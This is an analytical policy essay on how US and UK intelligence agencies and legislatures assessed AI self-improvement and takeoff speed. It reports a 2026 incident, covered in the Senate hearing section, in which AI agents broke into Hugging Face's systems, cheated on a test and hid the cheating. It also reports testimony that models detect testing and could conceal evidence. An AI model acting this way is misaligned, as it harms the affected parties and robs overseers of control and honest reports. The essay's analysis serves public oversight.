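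The agencies also wrote that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage. The size of that advantage depends on takeoff speed, which they did not discuss. Suppose that two countries automate AI research six months apart, and that automation makes progress ten times faster in each. By the time the second country automates its research, the first will have made another five years of progress at the old pace. If automation does not speed up progress, the first country will be only six months ahead. Theft could erase the lead in either case, so a government that expected a fast takeoff would have more reason to protect its companies' models from spies.

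### Human control in the 2026 testimony

The 2026 assessment's introduction to AI addresses control in one sentence, which states that humans must maintain control of the machines and of how people use AI. A later paragraph on weapons, cyber operations and intelligence analysis calls for careful engineering to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before wide deployment.

Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, used stronger words when she presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She repeated the phrase to the House the next day, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026). The phrase concerns loss of control and could apply to a drone as easily as to an AI that does research.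 It does not address how fast AI will improve.

Gabbard told both committees that the statements conveyed the agencies' assessment, not personal opinion. But the sentence on control lacks the phrase "the IC (intelligence community) assesses", which begins many of the judgements in the statements. It is closer to a statement of policy, and no event could show it to be wrong.

In the written version of the Senate statement, the ODNI (2026), the office Gabbard led, wrote that AI adoption at scale would pose risks "even if China does completely overtake the U.S." This may be a drafting mistake, since the argument makes more sense with a "not" after "does". Gabbard left the clause out of both speeches. It would be unwise to read it as a forecast that China will overtake the U.S.

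### Why self-improvement is missing

The most likely reason is the job Congress gave the agencies. A 2020 law requires the U.S. Intelligence Community to report each year on worldwide threats to US national security, and the 2026 assessment covers the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year". Most of its pages are about foreign governments, criminals and terrorist groups. The leading AI companies are American, and US rules restrict how intelligence agencies collect information about American people and companies. An intelligence explosion at one of these companies would therefore fall largely outside the agencies' normal work, at least until a foreign state tried to steal or exploit the results.

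That does not explain why the public assessment does not address whether Chinese companies are automating their AI research. Such automation would be a foreign development with obvious consequences for US security, and the agencies could report it without collecting anything on Americans.

The agencies also apply the one-year focus loosely. In the same document, they project that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from over 3,000 to over 16,000 by 2035. They also explain what a quantum computer powerful enough to break current encryption would do, although no country has built one. They call the timeframe for the move to quantum computing unclear and list the obstacles, from hardware to algorithms.

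They could have written about the full automation of AI research in the same way, as a threshold that nobody has reached, with large consequences and an uncertain date. They might find the quantum case easier because codebreaking is part of their work, and because it is much clearer whether a computer can break a given code than whether AI has automated research. The mandate makes them unlikely to discuss self-improvement, but it doesn't forbid it.

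Politics may also affect what the agencies leave out. Defense One notes that the 2026 assessment and the Senate hearing did not meaningfully mention AI in disinformation or election interference, which officials had discussed at length in 2024. Over the same period, Republicans and the Trump administration had dismantled efforts to counter misinformation. Defense One reports that the threat remained and that European officials were still warning about it. If a prominent topic can disappear from the public text within two years, the absence of a more speculative one is hard to interpret.

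### What the public versions can show

Classified work might contain much more. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the assessment, offers policymakers additional information in a classified setting. The agencies could have studied recursive self-improvement in detail and kept the results secret, either to protect their sources or because the analysis concerned a particular Chinese laboratory.

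The omission of a fast takeoff from the assessment is only weak evidence that the agencies don't take one seriously, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that they do. If they do, there is a 90% chance that they would still leave it out of a short public document about threats in the coming year. If they don't, they would certainly leave it out. After finding no mention of it in the assessment, the observer should lower the 50% to about 47%. The omission would be stronger evidence only if agencies that worried about a takeoff would normally say so in public.

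The published text is better evidence of what the agencies were willing to tell Congress and the public. They said that China is the strongest competitor and that AI autonomy carries risks. They did not attach fixed probability words, such as "likely" or "almost certainly", to any claim in the 2026 AI section, although they use them elsewhere, as when they wrote that North Korea and other states will "almost certainly" keep improving their missiles. The AI section therefore has no explicit estimate of the pace of AI progress that anyone could check a year later.

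### Executive documents that come closer

In his October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, President Joe Biden directed the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers were to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.

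The last item is a form of AI research automation, and its inclusion in a list of national security threats is significant. But the memorandum addresses whether a model can build other dangerous models, not how much faster AI would then improve. A model that could cheaply reproduce an existing system would be a serious security problem even if it never produced anything better, because more people could build dangerous AI. The tests were also voluntary, so a company could have declined.

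Eight months before Biden signed the memorandum, Gladstone AI, a small company that advises on AI risk, completed a report that the State Department had commissioned in 2022. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people, including government officials and employees of frontier AI companies, and warned that advanced AI could in the worst case threaten human extinction. The two main dangers it named were the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over AI. The report is the most alarming of these documents but the weakest evidence of what the government believed. A disclaimer states that it does not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government.

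Gladstone cited public statements by leading AI companies that AGI could arrive by 2028. It also informally asked some experts at frontier companies how likely an AI incident with global and irreversible effects was during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. No such incident happened, though this does not prove the estimates wrong. Both the 2028 date and the risk estimates came from people in the industry, and neither measures takeoff speed, because they concern when AGI will arrive and how likely it is that AI will cause serious harm. The State Department paid Gladstone to collect these views but did not endorse them.

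The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, returned to the theme of competition. It promised to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and new weapons, but did not discuss recursive self-improvement. It also told the intelligence agencies to work with other departments to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, a less noticed measure that matters more for takeoff speed. If officials carried this out, they may have evidence about research automation in China that the public assessment leaves out.

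### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must analyse the likely path of advanced AI, and of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons. It must also assess the progress of rivals such as China and Russia, and work out how the department should adopt and oversee systems more advanced than any in use today. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. The committee's task is much more modest than the US-China commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI.

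The assignment covers the path to AGI in more detail than what comes after it. A committee could fulfil most of the assignment by giving a range of arrival dates and comparing national programmes, without estimating whether AI would then take months or decades to move far beyond human ability. For military planning, the speed of that later progress may matter more than the arrival date. A department that takes several years to buy a new system could adapt to AGI in 2030 if progress afterwards were slow, but if it were fast, the system might be obsolete before delivery, whatever the date of AGI.

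The steering committee has an advantage over the annual threat assessment because it covers the technology itself, not only what foreign states do with it, so it can consider American and Chinese companies together. But the Pentagon is also a customer of AI companies, and officials who want to buy more of their products may be less sceptical than others about what those products will soon be able to do.

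### The October 2026 task force

On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump announced a White House task force on AI called the "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will head it. The director is now Jay Clayton, who had a Senate confirmation hearing in July. Trump had met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

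Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. This range fits a body that will advise on policy, whereas an intelligence estimate would normally draw on a much narrower group. The announcement shows that the White House now wants the head of the intelligence community to work on AI at home as well as abroad. Despite the task force's name, it is not evidence that the government expects superintelligence soon.

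The pairing with the FTC could be useful. The FTC, which regulates competition and consumer protection, can order American companies to answer detailed questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and three large technology companies about their investments and partnerships. Similar orders could cover the share of research that AI does, or how companies divide their chips between running experiments and running AI researchers. Intelligence agencies could then compare the answers with what they know about China. The companies would want to keep their answers secret, so the public might learn little, but the government would have evidence that METR could obtain only with Anthropic's consent.

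### British agencies

The head of MI5, the UK's domestic security agency, has spoken more openly about AI as a danger in its own right. In the October 2025 annual threat update, Ken McCallum described the risk that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human oversight and control. McCallum spoke as an optimist about technology on the whole and said this was not a forecast of a Hollywood film plot. But McCallum also said it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, even though AI might never mean people harm.

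McCallum's statement is close to what Gabbard told Congress five months later, but he placed the risk in the future and said that MI5, AISI and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ should already be thinking about it. The statement widened what MI5 considers its business to include a threat without a hostile person behind it. It did not include a date, a probability or a view on automated AI research.

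GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre has come closer to forecasting the pace of AI progress, though only for cyberattacks. Its May 2025 assessment, the source of the 95% estimate repeated in the International AI Safety Report, also judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled attackers would need to remain involved. Because the centre specified a capability, a date and a probability, readers can check whether the capability arrived sooner than it expected. No public assessment by the US intelligence community makes a comparable forecast for AI research.

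## Testimony and commission reports in the US Congress

Unlike the intelligence agencies, witnesses before Congress have publicly given dates and probabilities for the automation of AI research. On 30 September 2026, a former OpenAI employee told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of such automation by the end of 2028. No congressional body appears to have published its own estimate of takeoff speed.

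A hearing transcript is good evidence of what witnesses believe and what members worry about. Witnesses at many of these hearings testified under oath, which is a reason to think their forecasts were sincere, but not that they were accurate. Unlike testimony, a finding requires members or commissioners to agree on its text.

### The hearings of 2023

The first major Senate hearing on generative AI took place on 16 May 2023. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), senators' opening statements dealt more with AI's effects than with how fast it might improve. The chairman, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs. Missouri Republican Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. But Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin did address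 pace, saying that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down and that the Senate would have to scramble to keep up.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested licences for models above a certain level of capability. During questioning, he gave self-replication as an example of a dangerous ability. This differs from self-improvement, because a system can copy itself without getting better.

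Two months later, witnesses began to give timeframes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks in two to three years. He expected the risks from truly autonomous models to come later, but perhaps not much later. Bengio said that human-level AI could be a few years or a few decades away, and that he found the shorter timeframe, such as five years, really worrying. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he added that his fellow Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had also revised their estimates.

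Blumenthal then told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". This was a much shorter timeline than any of the three had given. The two-to-three-year forecast was about biological misuse, and Bengio had said superhuman AI could take decades. Bengio repeated his full range in reply.

At the July hearing, Blumenthal attributed the accelerating pace of AI development to more and faster chips and better algorithms. Nobody raised the possibility that AI could speed up its own development. The closest anyone came was in an exchange about low-paid contractors in Kenya, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Amodei told Hawley that Anthropic's training method let one copy of an AI system help train another, which reduced the need for human labour. This was a small step towards automating AI development,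 but they discussed it only as a matter of working conditions.

Senate leaders also held private forums on AI in 2023, including one on 6 December titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Russell (2023) asked how people can keep power forever over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. In May 2024, the four senators who organised the forums published a policy roadmap in which they asked committees to define AGI better and work out how likely it was.

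### Insiders, security experts and companies

The Judiciary subcommittee heard from former insiders on 17 September 2024. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, testified that a company could build AGI in as little as three years. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who later co-wrote the Georgetown workshop report, said many people inside leading companies thought AGI might be 10 or 20 years away, and some thought it could take only one to three. Toner's testimony is the more useful summary of opinion because it included longer estimates. Both witnesses discussed when AGI would arrive, not takeoff speed.

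In March 2025, a Senate Armed Services subcommittee considered a more sudden change. Mitre (2025), of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, asked in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* what the government would do if, within the next few years, a company announced a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his warning about the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". Mitre used the example to discuss cyberattacks. The same model could also work on AI research, where it might start a feedback loop if it had enough compute for experiments. Mitre's question was a planning exercise, and he gave no probability.

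Other hearings that year focused on competition. On 8 May, two years after proposing licences, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release models would be disastrous for US leadership. On 25 June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the House committee on competition with China that he expected truly transformative AI by the end of 2026. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, responded by treating superintelligence as an existential threat, which few members had done in a hearing before. The end of 2026 is now close, but it is hard to say whether Clark was right because there is no agreed test of what counts as transformative.

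A year later, the industry's message to Congress was calmer. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that representatives of Google and of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier AI, testified on 4 June 2026. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the forum's director said that the latest models followed long-term trends and were not a sudden jump. This is evidence against a takeoff having already begun, but much weaker evidence about the future, because a feedback loop could build up from a steady trend.

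### The incident that led to the 2026 hearing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Senator Bernie Sanders and two members of the House called for hearings, and 20 representatives signed a letter asking for them. In early September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found no committee preparing a hearing. The Senate had about eight weeks of sessions left in the year and the House six, and members were busy with a budget bill, the Iran war and the midterm elections.

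Some members acted without waiting for a hearing. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Representative Sam Liccardo warned in a newsletter that an "intelligence explosion" could lead to a tyranny of AI agents, and called for mandatory transparency and testing. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

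Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September. The planned speakers were Hinton, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, and Cotra, who had investigated the break-in. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme. Private briefings can change senators' minds, but they leave no transcript for others to check.

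### The hearing of 30 September 2026

Two weeks later, Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI before a subcommittee of the Senate homeland security committee. Five witnesses testified: Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception; Chris Painter of METR; Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only five days before the hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

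Kokotajlo used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI, and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He said AI already writes almost all the code at such companies, and that the companies are starting to train it to do the rest of the research. He and his team thought the companies could succeed "any year now", and his personal guess was about a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

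If the chance were the same every month, this estimate would imply slightly more than a one-in-four chance of automation within a year of the hearing. But the estimate covers only the date of automation. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) says nothing about the pace afterwards except that everything would happen "faster and faster".

Kokotajlo spent more time on control. About a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he expected automated companies to have swarms hundreds of times larger. He said people would be like a board of directors, dependent on explanations written by AI. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. He also argued that faults would become harder to detect, because AI systems increasingly know when people are testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at hacking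 and could hide the evidence.

Painter described a July incident in which OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this. His evidence was the most concrete of the hearing, and it supports Kokotajlo's concerns about oversight. It does not show that AI research is about to be automated, since agents can evade controls without being good researchers.

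Hobbhahn said that leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's estimate but weaker, because something that could happen may still be unlikely. Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego asked him how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," because researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that witnesses also discussed recursive self-improvement, which was missing from the July 2023 hearing.

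Gaudette testified that AI was making attacks on infrastructure faster and easier but was not necessarily creating new kinds. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had directed an attacker towards a water utility's control network and tried thousands of passwords, but it could not get in because the utility had changed the default ones. Even if AI improves very quickly, basic precautions may still stop some attacks.

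### Proposals to slow automated research

Kokotajlo wanted the government to make AI companies more transparent and to redirect their compute. He thought METR's investigation showed why transparency was needed, because OpenAI had let METR study only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose incident logs, how they divide their compute, and information that would help predict AI progress.

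He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their compute on AI R&D, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. Under the formula that Tadepalli used for Anthropic, an 80% cut in research compute would slow software progress to slightly under half its previous speed if research labour stayed the same. The slowdown would be greater if the companies also had fewer chips to run AI researchers. But a limit on the share of compute weakens as companies grow. If a company's total compute increased fivefold, 10% of the new total would equal half of the old one.

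Hobbhahn recommended giving independent researchers the same access as employees throughout development, and keeping AI reasoning readable. Ohm focused on liability. He wanted developers to pay for deaths, serious injuries and damage to critical infrastructure caused by their AI agents, even without proof of negligence. He also pointed out that many criminal laws require proof of human intent.

Liability is better suited to the Hugging Face incident than to an intelligence explosion. A company has a reason to prevent harm if a court can make it pay afterwards. Liability works poorly when the damage would exceed everything the company owns, or when AI progress is so fast that a lawsuit would end several generations of models too late.

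### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Senators disagreed about regulation and about China, and the division did not follow party lines exactly.

| Senator | Position at the hearing |
|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (R) | Make companies liable for reckless design; no exemption from competition law for AI companies |
| Andy Kim (D) | Voluntary commitments are not enough |
| Richard Blumenthal (D) | Have the Department of Energy test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
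| Ashley Moody (R) | Interested in transparency and incident reporting |
| Rick Scott (R) | The United States must stay competitive with China |
| Joni Ernst (R) | Strengthen safeguards but keep developing, because China would not pause |
| Gary Peters (D) | Slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits |
| Ruben Gallego (D) | Doubts that China would let AI agents run out of control |

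Gallego argued that a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would hardly allow rogue agents into its economy. This is a good reason to expect China to control how people use AI, but a weaker reason to expect it to slow its research, since a government can restrict chatbots and still pay laboratories to automate AI development.

Ernst may well be right that China would not join a pause, but how much the United States would lose by slowing down depends partly on how much Chinese companies learn from American ones. Kokotajlo said that limits on US companies could slow China's progress too. In 2023, Russell had told the Judiciary subcommittee that Chinese developers were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. If that were still true, slower American progress would give them less to copy, but if China had strong methods of its own, it could overtake the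 United States.

Kokotajlo said that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but had not yet meaningfully done so. Rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law, so without an exemption the government would probably have to impose the limits itself. Hawley, however, said he was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction and was mainly concerned about cyberattacks. He and Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced plans for a bill that would impose civil and criminal penalties on companies whose agents hack other systems, but would not directly limit automated research.

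### What congressional bodies concluded

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has 12 members appointed by congressional leaders. In November 2024, its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence supply orders. The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task.

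The commission provided little analysis of whether such a programme could succeed, or of how fast AI would improve afterwards. Journalist Garrison Lovely objected that it had offered almost no evidence that China was racing to build AGI, and pointed out technical mistakes in the report. Commissioner Jacob Helberg defended the recommendation, saying that China was racing towards AGI and that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can shift the balance of power. He did not address whether a crash programme would help in his defence of the recommendation.

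A lead of a few months would justify a huge emergency programme only if AI improved very fast after AGI, but the government would then have the least time to make the system safe. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, added that a rival would probably respond, possibly by sabotaging the project. The commission's November 2025 report proposed other priorities, including US leadership in quantum computing by 2030 and a single body to run export controls and sanctions.

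The House's 24-member bipartisan task force on AI published a report in December 2024 with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The report's chapters cover subjects such as privacy, jobs, energy and health care, and none is devoted to AI that improves itself. The task force advised Congress to legislate in small steps, because AI was changing quickly and nobody could foresee every problem. This is sensible if Congress has time to learn from each law before writing the next, but it might manage only the first step in a takeoff that lasted a year or two.

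The Congressional Research Service prepares background papers for members of Congress and does not recommend policy. Its papers can explain the dispute over AGI and set out the options, but members still have to judge which risks to prepare for.

A new joint committee, with members from both chambers, could make that judgement. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* describes automated AI R&D as a potential threat to the world that is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. So far, committees responsible for the courts, the armed forces, commerce, homeland security and China have each examined the part of AI closest to their work. A joint committee could examine the whole feedback loop, and with subpoena power it could demand the companies' figures on research compute and automation.

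### How the choice of witnesses shapes the record

Committee leaders choose most witnesses, so agreement on a panel is weak evidence of how common a view is among experts. Suppose a third of experts expected a fast takeoff. Three experts chosen at random would all expect one only about 4% of the time, but a chairman could easily find three who did. Kokotajlo, Hobbhahn and Painter, who testified in September 2026, all came from organisations that study the dangers of advanced AI. They were well placed to explain the July incident, but no witness represented researchers who expect a compute shortage or slow adoption to hold AI back.

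The topic of a hearing also influences what witnesses discuss. Executives at a hearing on winning the AI race will talk about chips, energy and regulation, and cybersecurity experts will talk about attacks. AI self-improvement can be missing from the transcript even if every witness worries about it.

Because Altman was absent, Kokotajlo had to rely on outside estimates of how OpenAI uses its compute, and the senators could not ask the company to correct them. A more informative hearing would include a company executive, an independent evaluator and a sceptic of fast takeoff, and senators would ask each of them when AI will do most AI research and how much faster progress would then be.

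## Committee reports in the UK Parliament

In February 2024, a House of Lords committee judged that existential risks from AI were almost certain not to materialise within three years. No other UK parliamentary committee appears to have given such a timeframe. In November 2026, a House of Commons committee concluded that frontier AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, but the summary of its report contains no estimate of takeoff speed.

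### How a select committee reaches a finding

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, peers or both that examines a subject or a government department. It usually invites written evidence and then questions witnesses in public. Staff draft a report for the chair, and the members amend and agree it in private, voting if they have to. Its findings are therefore what a majority of the politicians on the committee would accept, which may not match the balance of expert opinion.

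The government has two months to respond to a committee's recommendations, according to the cover page of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The government can reject all of the recommendations. Committees can summon people and documents within the UK, but they have few ways to punish a refusal and no power over witnesses abroad.

Each question in a transcript has a number, so readers can often trace a finding to particular witnesses. The Lords inquiry had reached question 130 by its thirteenth session, when the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, appeared (the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023)).

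### The Commons science committee, 2023 and 2024

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard from Oxford researchers that AI could "kill everyone", according to Cherwell's *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*. In its interim report of August 2023, the committee listed twelve challenges for AI governance and put existential risk last, after subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. Members wrote that if AI might threaten human life, governance had to protect national security, but they did not judge how likely the threat was. They also wanted an AI bill in the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, but the speech that November did not include one.

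The final report, *Governance of AI*, followed in May 2024 and stressed public trust in AI. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and that the committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused. The testing gap is the report's most relevant finding for takeoff speed, because a government that cannot examine new models will struggle to notice that progress has sped up.

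### The Lords' time limits

The Lords' Communications and Digital Committee set out to examine how large language models would probably develop over the next three years, which explains the shorter of its two time limits. The table gives the wording from its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024.

| Risk | The committee's wording | When the limit expires |
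|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: thousands of UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damage | "not likely within three years", though this "cannot be ruled out" | February 2027 |
| Existential, short term | "almost certain existential risks will not manifest within three years" | February 2027 |
| Existential, long term | "highly likely not within the next decade" | February 2034 |

The committee would not rule out a catastrophe because nobody yet understood the next generation of models well and models that anyone can download were spreading. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports that the committee also gave as reasons that dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and uncontrollably and that there were no early warning indicators.

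The committee described existential risk as a slow process in which AI far more intelligent than people gradually enters important systems as governments and companies seek an advantage, and people later lose control. It noted that experts strongly disputed this scenario. It called "apocalyptic concerns" exaggerated, according to Research Live (2024), and did not want them to distract policymakers from immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

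The ten-year limit is hard to reconcile with that dismissal. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. If the committee meant the same, it left a 10% to 20% chance that an existential risk would materialise by 2034. If it meant something looser, the forecast is too vague to score properly.

The slow scenario also leaves out the automation of AI research, which does not depend on hospitals or armed forces adopting a new system.

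### How the Lords judgement has held up

The three-year limits expire in about two months, and nothing close to either threshold has happened in the UK. One of the most serious recent incidents was a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions on 27 November 2026. According to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. The department took services offline, but regular payments continued and investigators had found no evidence that personal data had been stolen. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These events fit the committee's view that cyberattacks were a more immediate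 danger than human extinction.

Three years without a catastrophe are still weak evidence that the committee had the odds right. Suppose it put the chance of a catastrophe over those years at 5% and a critic put it at 30%. The chance of no catastrophe would be 95% if the committee was right and 70% if the critic was, which makes the outcome only about 1.4 times as likely under the committee's estimate.

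The remark about warning indicators has held up better than the time limits. Almost three years after the Lords report, the government still has no reliable warning indicator for a takeoff. According to *Burnham* (Self, 2026), AISI's directors wrote in their November 2026 letter to Burnham that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

The Lords committee's ten-year limit now looks less secure. Kokotajlo gives about a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028, which would leave five years before the limit ends. The committee was confident partly because it expected a gradual process, and evidence for a faster one has grown since.

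### Superintelligence in debates and inquiries

The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, more than nine months after its publication. One peer worried about the "breakneck pace" of development and the lack of meaningful regulation, as quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*. The new Labour government had promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but in November 2026 the UK still had no legal framework for frontier AI safety.

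Later debates covered control over AI more directly. In January 2026, a speaker in the Lords cited Russell's question of how people can keep power over entities more powerful than themselves, and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman's warning that AI's tendency towards autonomy makes it hard to contain (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems*, 2026). Neither point depends on takeoff speed. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, the minister's reply turned to growth zones and access to computing power (Parallel Parliament's *AI safety*, 2025).

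OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting rules applied to such incidents. She requested a reply within two weeks (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*). More than 70 MPs and peers urged Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake prepared to call for restrictions on superintelligent AI and an international agreement to control it (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

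The government said in a written answer on superintelligence, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". This suits a diagnostic tool bought by a hospital, which already has a regulator, but it fits AI research automation badly because that happens before there are any customers.

Witnesses to the human rights committee's inquiry included Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that people cannot control superintelligent AI. In the summary of its September 2026 report, the committee warned that AI development could outpace governments, but it concentrated on present harms such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners.

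### Guardrails for growth

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry into AI safety on 13 October 2026 and agreed its first report four weeks later. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It plans to make targeted requests for evidence over a long inquiry, and did not begin with the general call for written evidence that committees usually issue (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

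*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, says that frontier AI "is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". Two paragraphs later, it says more cautiously that risks from misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control "may outpace" people's ability to understand and reduce them. Eleven days after publication, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham that they believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but that they remained "highly uncertain".

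In its stronger wording, the committee compares the pace of AI development with the pace of work on safeguards. This is not a forecast of a fast takeoff, because AI advancing at a modest pace could still outpace safeguards if work on them were slower. The committee gives no measure of either pace, so it is unclear what evidence would show that the gap had closed.

Its economic figures assume gradual change. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, and calculates that the UK economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That would be a large gain for an ordinary technology, but a takeoff could make the estimate far too low, or irrelevant if people lost control of AI.

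### Controls inside AI companies

The committee found ten gaps in the UK's safety rules. The fourth, "insufficient controls on internal pre-release deployment, training and containment", matters most for AI research automation. The committee covers it in little more than a page and calls for containment to be enforceable, which suggests that a company's own promise to keep its agents inside a test environment would not be enough.

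How well the other proposed powers would work depends on whether they also cover models that companies use only internally.

| Gap in UK rules | What filling it could do about automated research |
|---|---|
| No legal power to access models | Let AISI test a model that is already doing research inside a company |
| No required safety evidence before release | Nothing, if the company never releases the model |
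| No mandatory incident reporting | Alert the government when research agents escape their limits |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Stop automated research, but only if "deployment" includes internal use |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Help staff to report automation that the company keeps secret |

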